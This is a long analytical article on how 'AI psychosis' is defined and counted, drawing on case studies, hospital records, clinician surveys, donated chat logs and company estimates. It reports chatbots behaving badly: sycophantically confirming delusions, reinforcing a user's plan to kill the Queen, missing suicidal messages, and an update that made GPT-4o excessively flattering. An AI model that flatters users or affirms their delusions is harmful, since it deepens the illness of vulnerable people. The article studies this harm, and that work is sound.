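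People with mania have an elated or irritable mood and abnormally high energy. They may sleep very little, talk very fast and believe they have exceptional talents. Some develop delusions and so are psychotic too, but others don't. OpenAI's combined category of "psychosis or mania" can therefore include people who have no delusions.

Most of the reported chatbot cases involve delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues say hallucinations are rare and disorganised speech is not prominent, which is why some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Tong and colleagues see a closer resemblance to schizophrenia, partly because the people affected often withdraw from friends and family. But withdrawal in schizophrenia usually means a loss of interest in company, whereas these users talk to the chatbot intensely. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that these users have shifted their social life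 to the chatbot rather than reduced it. Both papers rely heavily on press reports, and journalists rarely record the details a psychiatrist would need to settle this disagreement.

### The rival definitions

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues define AI psychosis most broadly, as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. This definition doesn't require psychosis, so someone who became anxious or whose eating disorder got worse after weeks of heavy use would qualify. It also sets no threshold for intense or prolonged use, so two raters could disagree about whether a person had enough exposure to count. The team conceded that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise (an LLM, or large language model, is the software behind a chatbot) but kept the popular name for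 simplicity.

Eleven months later, Joshua Au Yeung and a partly different group of co-authors used three terms in *An Echo Chamber of One* where the earlier paper had used one. "AI-associated psychosis" means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged use. "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" covers the whole range, from mild changes in thinking to severe illness. "AI psychosis" refers only to the popular label. They chose "associated" because nobody had established that the chatbots were the cause. A user who developed anxiety but no psychotic symptoms would count as a case of AI psychosis under the 2025 paper but not as a case of AI-associated psychosis under the 2026 one.

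The Vanderbilt definition, which covers only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, is narrower in a different way. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, defines AI psychosis as "psychosis-worsening chatbot use". It uses a separate label, "AI-related psychotic content", for patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A third group had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. Because the definition includes the word "worsening", raters had to judge whether chatbot use had made a patient's psychosis worse before they could count that patient.

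Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as "persistent false beliefs that are actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction". They exclude general emotional harm, unstable mood and trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human. The name is neutral about the chatbot's role, but the definition requires the chatbot to have helped build the belief, so a rater would need the chat log, or a very good account of it, to apply it. The term would be easier to use if it meant only fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen alongside chatbot use, whatever the chatbot contributed.

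*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that looser meaning, applying the term to sustained use associated with delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify, sometimes together with unstable mood or poor judgement. It calls the construct provisional. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) likewise uses the name only as a descriptive label and states that it is not proposing a new syndrome.

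Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" and say it is more precise about the cause. But they use "induced" to describe how the cases look, without claiming that chatbots caused them. Most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused", so the name is likely to mislead even when a paper qualifies it carefully.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous worked with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux to replace the single label "AI psychosis". In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, they distinguished four roles a chatbot can play in someone's psychosis. Torous explained the roles with examples in the *Harvard Gazette*.

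As a **catalyst**, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of them. Torous calls this the "classic or truest form" of AI psychosis and says it is very hard to prove, especially from press reports.

As an **amplifier**, a chatbot makes existing symptoms worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot starts keeping them up all night. They see fewer people and deteriorate.

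As a **co-author**, the chatbot helps develop a harmful story over many exchanges and encourages the user to act on it. Torous's example is a young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and court records showed that its replies had reinforced the idea.

The chatbot is the **object** of a delusion when the delusion is about the chatbot. Someone developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous points out that taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

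The roles are useful because they separate situations that call for different responses, but they can overlap. Catalyst and amplifier describe the chatbot's effect on the illness, co-author describes what happened in the conversation, and object describes the content of the belief, so one patient could fit three of them. Bergson and colleagues gave each patient a single role. Their two raters agreed 83.3% of the time, and a third settled the rest. No patient was assigned the co-author role, but that may be only because medical notes seldom record how a conversation developed.

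Accounts also define the roles differently. Torous describes amplification as happening to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Bergson and colleagues require only symptoms that were there before the chatbot made them worse. A student might be quietly suspicious of his flatmates for a month, never see a doctor, and then become much worse after a week of talking to a chatbot. He would fit Bergson and colleagues' definition of "amplifier" but not Torous's. He isn't clearly a catalyst case either, because his symptoms came first.

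### Four invented people

The definitions are easier to compare when we apply them to the same people. Imagine four:

- A has no psychiatric history and comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious and loves them.
- B has schizophrenia, and a chatbot endorses B's existing fear of persecution.
- C believes that an AI controls them but has never used a chatbot.
- D is isolated and depends on a chatbot for company but has no delusion.

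Some definitions need more detail than this. Suppose A, B and D have all used a chatbot for hours a day over several months, and D has become distressed as a result. A's belief grew out of the conversations and is now unshakeable, but A has not seen a doctor. B's psychiatrist has noted that B's fear grew stronger after the chatbot agreed with it, though the chatbot added nothing to the story.

| Definition | A | B | C | D | Cases |
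|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose popular use: AI is involved in any way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025: any adverse psychological symptoms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026: LLM-associated psychological destabilisation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026: AI-associated psychosis | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Olisaeloka and colleagues: delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
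| Augustin and colleagues: delusions built together with the chatbot | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Bergson and colleagues: psychosis-worsening use in diagnosed patients | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Each of the two narrowest definitions covers one case, but the person is different. Small changes in the story would also change who is counted. If A saw a psychiatrist who diagnosed a psychotic disorder and recorded the chatbot's role in it, the Vanderbilt count would rise to two, although A would be no more ill. If the chatbot had told B which neighbours were in on the plot, B would also meet the definition used by Augustin and colleagues.

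If the fear stayed the same, B would drop out of every row except the first. The chatbot's reply would still be a potential harm, because agreeing with a persecutory delusion could easily make it worse, but there would be no actual harm to count.

A psychiatrist would have to think about whether A has a delusion at all, even though A looks like the clearest case. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious. It is hard to call such a common belief a symptom, and it isn't clear what evidence could show A that it is false. The belief that this chatbot loves A in particular is a better candidate for a delusion, especially if A holds on to it whatever anyone says and rearranges their life around it.

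C has a real psychotic illness that involves AI, but long before chatbots, patients had delusions that radios, televisions or satellites were controlling them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of such cases, treats delusions about surveillance by recommendation algorithms separately from those that develop in long conversations with a chatbot. The Vanderbilt team reserved all four roles for people who had used a chatbot. If the "object" role required only a delusion about AI, C would count.

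D may be suffering as much as anyone on the list. The 2025 definition includes D because emotional dependency is among the harms it is meant to cover. Every definition based on psychosis or delusion excludes D, and none of the four roles fits D.

### Should it be a distinct condition?

The main practical argument for recognising AI-associated psychosis is that doctors are more likely to notice a condition that has a name. Au Yeung and colleagues draw a comparison with gaming disorder. The DSM-5 listed "Internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, the ICD-11 later included gaming disorder as a full diagnosis, and awareness of problematic gaming rose. If doctors knew of a similar chatbot-linked condition, they might routinely ask new patients about their chatbot use.

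Clinicians disagree about how many patients have AI psychosis. After reading about it in the news, Torous expected a wave of patients at his own clinic in Boston, but it never came. He told Harvard Gazette that people are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. The absence of such complaints is weak evidence that cases are rare, because people with a delusion generally don't think of it as an illness, let alone name its cause. Other clinicians do report cases. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to *The New York Times*, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI.

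These accounts are compatible, because Torous says catalyst cases are very rare and amplifier, co-author and object cases seem more common, and the psychologist's seven patients had delusions that got worse. The hundred clinicians who spoke to a reporter are also a poor guide to the thousands of others, who may have had no cases to describe.

Doctors can still ask about chatbot use without defining a new disease, just as they ask about alcohol and drugs whatever the diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest a similar "technological history" that would cover hours of use, loss of sleep, how attached the patient is to the chatbot, and whether the patient will share transcripts.

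Recognition could also give researchers shared criteria, though at present they have little to apply them to. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on invented scenarios. Shared criteria would let researchers combine studies from different hospitals, and regulators could use them to log cases. Britain's medicines regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme for reporting drug side effects, and Au Yeung and colleagues propose extending it to mental health harms from AI. But these uses require a surveillance definition, which officials can write before anyone knows what the illness is, as with EVALI.

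Au Yeung and colleagues think the greatest benefit of a recognised diagnosis may be pressure on AI companies. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General warned leading developers in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" AI was a danger to the public, and demanded more safeguards. OpenAI has added safeguards and funded research into AI and mental health. All of this happened without a recognised diagnosis, so the popular label was evidently enough to create pressure. A formal diagnosis might matter more to patients who need an insurer to take their problem seriously.

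Critics worry that people will treat a loose collection of reports as one disease because it has one name, an error called reification. Tong and colleagues list four situations that the reports probably mix together: an ordinary psychotic illness that happens to feature AI, psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, an overvalued idea strengthened by a flattering chatbot, and a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions. They say the existing reports don't provide a reliable way to distinguish these. The reports are also skewed towards dramatic stories, and nobody has comparable data on heavy users who come to no harm.

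A defender could reply that psychiatric categories are often useful before anyone shows that they describe a single disease. The DSM-5, for example, gave gaming disorder provisional status so that researchers could study it under common criteria. But this works only if people remember that the status is provisional, and the history of "AI psychosis" since 2025 suggests that many won't.

Existing diagnoses may also be sufficient. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, during long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was agitated, with racing thoughts and pressured speech, and had been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant. Her doctors called this AI-associated psychosis but thought her condition fitted brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis, both already in the diagnostic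 manuals. A psychiatrist can record one of those and list the chatbot as a contributing factor, as they would with bereavement or cannabis.

*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, describes chatbots as the latest of many technologies that patients have worked into their delusions. The usual objection is that a chatbot answers back. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but he can't say that about a chatbot. In the woman's case, the chat log showed the chatbot reassuring her that she was not crazy. The nearest precedent is folie à deux, in which one person comes to share another's delusion, and several researchers have proposed a digital version. But a new way of becoming deluded doesn't necessarily produce a new illness. If the symptoms, course and response to treatment turn out to be the same, clinicians should record the chatbot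 use in the patient's history rather than name a new disease after it.

The name "AI psychosis" also seems to imply that AI causes the psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that already vulnerable people are drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes them worse. Replacing "induced" with "associated" largely solves this problem in journal articles, but it won't change the wording newspapers use.

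The term "AI psychosis" could stigmatize people or help them. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people already use the language of severe mental illness to describe software failures, and that sensational coverage can make unusual but healthy experiences look like disease. They also think recognizing the condition could reassure patients that others take their experience seriously. Calling someone "psychotic" because they are attached to a chatbot is unlikely to reassure them, so the benefit depends on a narrow definition.

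A narrow definition, however, leaves out people like D. Chatbots may also endlessly reassure someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, or agree with a person who has anorexia that they need to lose weight. If doctors and regulators look only for psychosis, they may miss these harms. But if "AI psychosis" included them, its count would no longer measure psychosis, so it would be better to define and count each harm separately.

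Finally, a label can change the people it describes, which philosophers call a looping effect. Once "AI psychosis" is well known, users may reinterpret a confusing period of their lives as a case of it, and some will get the idea from a chatbot. Doctors and researchers will then hear these accounts and may revise the criteria to fit them. Reports could become more common and more alike even if the underlying illness has not changed.

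## What do medical records and personal reports count?

Researchers have looked for people harmed by chatbots mainly in clinicians' notes about their patients and in accounts volunteered by users and their families. Counts based on clinicians' notes include a patient only if a clinician thought the patient's chatbot use was worth writing down. A person is counted from a volunteered account only if someone decided that a chatbot had done harm and then found a researcher, a reporter or a support group to tell.

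### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt examined their medical records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. Bergson and colleagues started with 578,058 records from 215,712 people who received mental health care between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and 15 April 2026. They searched the records for keywords, kept only patients with a psychotic disorder and read the notes, which left 73 patients with a median age of 32.

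The three groups were 28 patients with AI psychosis, 28 with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 others who had used AI in neutral ways. Two raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. If that figure refers to the three groups, random sorting into groups of these sizes would have produced about 35% agreement, so kappa, which allows for chance, would be roughly 0.8. That is good agreement about what the notes contain, though a note may leave out most of what happened.

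In the AI psychosis group, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of a delusion in six and triggered new symptoms in three. One patient fitted none of the four roles.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI alone. Julia Sheffield, a co-author, suggested to Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about confusing experiences and take their questions to a chatbot. The notes might also exaggerate the pattern, because a doctor meeting a new patient takes a full history and looks for an explanation. When someone with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, the doctor already has an explanation and may not ask about chatbots.

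A first psychotic episode can occur in someone who already had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Bergson and colleagues reserved the catalyst role for previously healthy people, so only 11% of the group were catalyst cases, although 61% had a first episode.

### Recounting the same patients

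Nobody needs to reread the notes to get a different prevalence. The published groups are enough:

| Who counts as a case | Patients | Share of 215,712 |
|---|---|---|
| Previously healthy people in whom a chatbot triggered psychosis | 3 | 0.0014% |
| Patients with AI psychosis in their first psychotic episode | 17 | 0.0079% |
| All patients with AI psychosis | 28 | 0.013% |
| The same, plus patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use | 56 | 0.026% |
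| All patients with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI | 73 | 0.034% |

A newspaper could therefore report that AI psychosis affects one psychiatric patient in 72,000 or one in 3,900, depending on whether it used the first row or the fourth. The first row matches what Torous called the truest form of the condition, while the fourth is closer to popular usage. The last row includes the neutral users, so it is not a count of harm.

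Definitions can also loosen when others summarise a study. Psychiatric News describes the 28 patients as having psychosis "linked with AI chatbot use", which omits the requirement that the use made the psychosis worse. It also calls the condition "AI-induced psychosis", although in most of these cases the symptoms came first.

The denominator is a separate problem. Only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder could be cases, but the denominator of 215,712 includes everyone who received mental health care for any condition. Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". The denominator of such a rate would normally include only patients with that diagnosis. If one in 20 patients had it, for example, the denominator would be about 10,800 and the rate 0.26%, twenty times the published figure.

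The diagnosis rule also excluded other harms, such as a worsening eating disorder, unless the patient had a psychotic disorder too.

### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard used a broader definition in Denmark. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings of "ChatGPT", which the team got from ChatGPT itself. The search matched 181 of more than ten million notes, belonging to 126 patients.

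Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They looked for potentially harmful consequences of any kind, whether or not the patient had a psychotic disorder, and found them in 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five had used it for obsessive calorie counting, and a few others had worsening mania or used it compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts.

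The Danish rate is 38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%, about five times the Vanderbilt rate. If we count only the 11 patients with worsened delusions, it falls to 0.02%, and with so few cases the remaining difference from Vanderbilt's 0.013% could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two hospitals therefore seems to come from how the researchers defined harm. The 0.07% matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, since the Danish figure covers nearly three years and includes patients with eating disorders.

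The word "potentially" also widens the count. The 38 would include a patient whose delusions grew worse, and also a patient who asked a chatbot how to injure themselves but may have come to no harm.

The searches also differed. Vanderbilt's keywords included "AI", whereas the Danish team would have missed a note that named only Gemini or Replika. That omission could be large, because ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, and a search built around that name might have missed some of the other 13.

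### What nobody wrote down

Only 126 of the 54,000 Danish patients, or about one in 430, had notes that mentioned a chatbot. Very likely, more of them had used one by mid-2025. Petrova says doctors in the region don't routinely ask, which probably explains the low number. Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and he is probably right that the count is too low. Nobody can say by how much, because the notes don't record chatbot use by patients whose doctors never asked about it.

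Dividing by the number of patients with documented chatbot use greatly overstates the risk for an ordinary patient who uses a chatbot. Chatbots potentially harmed 38 of 126 such patients (30%) in Denmark and 28 of 45 (62%) at Vanderbilt. These percentages are too high because clinicians have far more reason to record that ChatGPT told a patient the neighbours were spying on them than that a patient planned a holiday with it.

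The Danish team found more notes describing harm over time, and Østergaard says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. Vanderbilt's clinicians had noticed a rise before the count there began, so their notes may be better than most on this subject.

The Danish researchers also recorded benefits. They found 32 patients who had used a chatbot to understand their symptoms, for company or as a kind of talk therapy, and another 20 who had used one for practical tasks. A patient who used a chatbot for company and became less lonely would be included in the Danish count, but would appear in Vanderbilt's results only as "neutral", if at all.

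### Asking the clinicians

Clinicians remember things they never wrote down, so a survey could in principle find cases that a records search would miss. The cases that more than 100 clinicians described to *The New York Times* in January 2026 vary widely, as the summary by Becker's Behavioral Health shows. Some patients seemed addicted, and one clinician called the chatbot a patient's "meth". Other patients had delusions.

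One account does include a denominator. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in the previous year, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. That is about 7%, but people whom a court sends for psychiatric evaluation after a violent crime are not typical chatbot users.

Sheffield, a Vanderbilt psychologist, reported seven patients in one year, while records from the whole medical centre yielded 28 in more than three years. Either Sheffield sees an unusual share of such patients or the notes miss many of them. Sheffield specialises in psychotic and delusional disorders and gave the *Times* an interview, according to Shrinks Rap's *Can AI Bots Cause Delusions?*. Some of the seven patients may be among the 28, so adding the two figures could count the same patients twice.

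With so few detailed cases in circulation, there is a real risk of counting the same one twice. The 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother very likely appears in both a published case report and a psychiatrist's account to the *Times*. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* also seems to open with her story.

Formal surveys have clearer questions but often count clinicians instead of patients. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed US psychologists and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3% (*Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*). Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on the chatbots and 15% said patients were developing "distorted thinking or delusions".

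The 15% is a share of psychologists. Suppose 100 psychologists each have 40 patients, and 15 of them each have one patient with this problem. The survey result would be 15%, but only 15 of 4,000 patients, or 0.4%, would be affected. The survey would also count a psychologist with seven such patients the same as a psychologist with one. Psychologists who had seen something worrying may have been more willing to answer, which could greatly affect the result because about 94% of those invited did not complete the survey.

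"Distorted thinking" is also much broader than delusion. Therapists use similar language for the ordinary habit of assuming the worst, which is common in anxiety and depression. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports the same 15% as psychologists whose patients "developed delusional thinking", leaving out "distorted thinking".

In another survey, the definition changed between the question and the reported result. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members in early 2026 whether they had treated patients whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced by" AI, and 31 of the 93 who answered (33.3%) said yes. The society reported this as the share who had encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. That description includes a patient who practises breathing exercises with a chatbot, whom the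 question might exclude. The 33.3% therefore can't be used as the share of clinicians who have seen AI psychosis.

### Donated chat logs

A chat log can show what the user and the chatbot wrote, which medical notes and clinicians' memories can't do reliably. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families reported it. Participants came through journalists, a public call for volunteers, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them.

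The study included only people with both a report of harm and a readable log in English that showed signs of delusion, so all 19 participants appear delusional by design. All 19 also treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. This is weaker evidence of illness than it sounds, because the belief is fairly common and the study had no comparison group of heavy users who were well.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for features of a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to every message. It flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. A wider category, which also includes treating the chatbot as a person and talk of AI "awakening", covered more than 45% of all messages from users and chatbots. Both figures are shares of messages, not of people, and some users sent tens of thousands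 of messages.

The team then compared the model's labels with those of human raters on a sample of 560 messages, half of them chosen because the model had flagged them. The model agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so without this check the count of violent messages would have been 62% higher. Roleplay repeatedly caused difficulty. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that rests on a model's labels, including their own.

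Logs are probably best for studying potential harm. The team found in them, for instance, that chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4% of the suicidal messages. But a log doesn't contain a diagnosis, and it usually can't show what happened after the chat ended.

### Reports to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project has also collected written accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed those submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates, blank forms and accounts with too little detail left 95 first-hand reports from users and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from relatives and partners. Some of these people may also have given their logs to Moore and colleagues.

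A case here is a report that a chatbot harmed someone's mental health. Pairs of raters with clinical experience marked each feature, such as delusions, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and only "present" counted in the results. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. The other 83 (45%) did not clearly describe delusions, though some mentioned possible ones. Across all 185 reports, 24 people used a chatbot compulsively, 21 had anxiety, 12 had depression and two had an eating disorder. Describing all 185 as cases of AI psychosis would overstate the number by at least 80%, unless many of the possible delusions were real.

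The reports have no denominator, because nobody knows how many people were harmed but never heard of the project, or how many used chatbots without trouble. Morrin and colleagues say they are looking for early warning signs, not estimating prevalence.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The dates when the form was open may be enough to explain this cluster. People wrote in between August and February, and their symptoms had typically lasted about four months, so they would mostly be describing events that began between April and October. Morrin and colleagues mention growing use as a possible explanation. They also note that OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month.

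### Which judgements raters agree on

Before a third rater settled the disagreements, the pairs agreed on some features far more than on others:

| Feature | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

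A death or a hospital admission is a distinct event that the person reporting it normally states outright, so a rater only has to find the sentence. To identify a delusion, the rater has to judge how firmly someone held a belief and whether they ever tested it, often from a few lines written months later. The pairs of raters disagreed about delusions in 54 of the 185 reports, which is high relative to the total of 102.

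Judging a first presentation is even harder, because the rater must decide whether the person is mentally ill, whether the illness is new and whether anything similar happened before. Few people would think to mention all of this on a web form.

The kappa of 0.27 for harm to others is surprisingly low for what looks like a concrete event. This is partly because such harm was rare. The raters disagreed on about 12 reports, more than the final count of five. The category may also have been vague, since a rater could reasonably hesitate over whether to count a threat, a shove or a neglected child.

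The perfect kappa for suicide is based on only four deaths. If one rater had missed one of them, kappa would have fallen to about 0.85. Nobody checked the deaths against official records, and even verifying a death would not show whether the chatbot contributed to it.

### Users and their relatives

First-hand and second-hand reports give quite different pictures of the same kind of harm:

| Feature marked as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
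|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Relatives can report a delusion that the user doesn't recognise. But they are less likely to have read the conversations, which probably explains why only one second-hand report clearly described the chatbot encouraging harm.

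Morrin and colleagues suggest that the cases relatives report may also be more severe. Hospital admissions give little support to that idea, because the two groups had nearly the same rates of admission overall and of involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%). The groups differ most on features that depend on the observer's point of view.

The form itself produced some of the difference, because people usually mention more of whatever a form asks about. The version for relatives asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and whether they had said the AI was conscious, and both features are much more common in the second-hand reports.

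The version for second-hand reports had no question about earlier diagnoses. As a result, only 8.9% of second-hand reports mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of first-hand ones, and the combined figure of 32.4% is almost certainly too low. The finding that 44.9% of all the reports describe a new mental illness is hard to trust for the same reason, because some of those people may have had an earlier illness that their relatives didn't know about or didn't mention. Raters at Vanderbilt, who could read the patients' histories, judged only three of 28 patients to have been healthy before.

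## What do AI companies count, and can their figures be compared?

AI companies can search millions of conversations, so they can count users who have never seen a doctor or blamed a chatbot for anything. But they see only what people type. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. In January 2026, a team led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a study of 1.5 million conversations. The best-known figures from the two measure different things. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who may be ill, while the Anthropic-led study's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly.

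### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI gave two rates for each of three categories, one for users active in a given week and one for messages:

| Category | Users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%: possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01%: the same |
| Suicide | 0.15%: explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%: explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
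| Emotional reliance | 0.15%: potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%: the same |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, the number that the Australian Psychological Society gives for suicide.

The suicide rates use different thresholds as well as different units. A user's hint that they would rather not wake up tomorrow could count toward the message rate but not the user rate, which requires an explicit indicator. The share of users who give any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

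The psychosis category also has a high threshold because OpenAI's taxonomy, the written guide that defines its categories, treats "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than an emergency. A calm user who is convinced they have worked out how to travel faster than light might not be counted. About half of the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied involved pseudoscientific theories of this kind, so the 0.07% figure could leave out many such people.

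The three user rates can't simply be added because, as OpenAI notes, some people show signs in more than one category. The share of users in at least one category could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the categories overlap as much as possible, to 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all. That is 1.2 million to about 3 million people a week.

### How many people is 0.07%?

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that "even small differences in how we measure them" can change its numbers significantly. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the detector's error rates or say whether the 0.07% has been corrected for them.

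If it is a raw count, false alarms alone could account for it. The true number is surely above zero, but differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in specificity change the picture completely:

| Specificity | False alarms per week | True cases flagged per week |
|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 560,000 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| 99.97% | 240,000 | 320,000 |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 480,000 |

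The true number could also be higher than 560,000. If the specificity were 99.99% and the detector caught only half of the true cases, there would be about 960,000 true cases. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Some of them rated how well ChatGPT responded to people in distress, but those ratings don't measure how accurately the detector identifies these people.

Converting the weekly count to a yearly one adds more uncertainty. If the weekly count stays constant, the conversion is:

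People flagged in a year = weekly count × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which each person is flagged

If each person is flagged in four weeks of the year, the yearly total is 7.3 million people. The total could range from 560,000, if the same people are flagged every week, to 29 million, if different people are flagged every week. Neither extreme is realistic. Episodes of psychosis and mania often last for weeks or months, so people who are ill and keep using ChatGPT will probably be flagged repeatedly.

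False alarms may recur less often than true cases, for example when someone makes a single odd joke. If so, they would make up a larger share of a yearly count than of a weekly one. If each true case in the second row of the table were flagged in ten weeks of the year, while the false alarms fell on different people every week, the detector would flag about 830,000 true cases and 20.8 million healthy people over the year. The positive predictive value would drop from 29% for a week to 4% for the year.

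OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the number of different accounts it flags in a month and in a year. It could also report how many accounts it flags in at least two separate weeks, a count that would exclude many one-off mistakes.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) set out to measure disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

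The type of disempowerment closest to AI-associated delusions is "reality distortion potential", which has four levels:

- **None:** Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- **Mild:** Claude flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** Claude endorses a questionable belief or fails to challenge a significant misperception.
- **Severe:** Claude confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information.

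These levels depend mainly on what Claude wrote. If a user says that the secret services are following them and Claude gently disputes it, the conversation should be rated "none", although OpenAI's approach might well flag the user. A conversation can also be rated severe without the user being ill. In one of the team's examples, a user who may only be gullible claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and the chatbot responds as if impressed.

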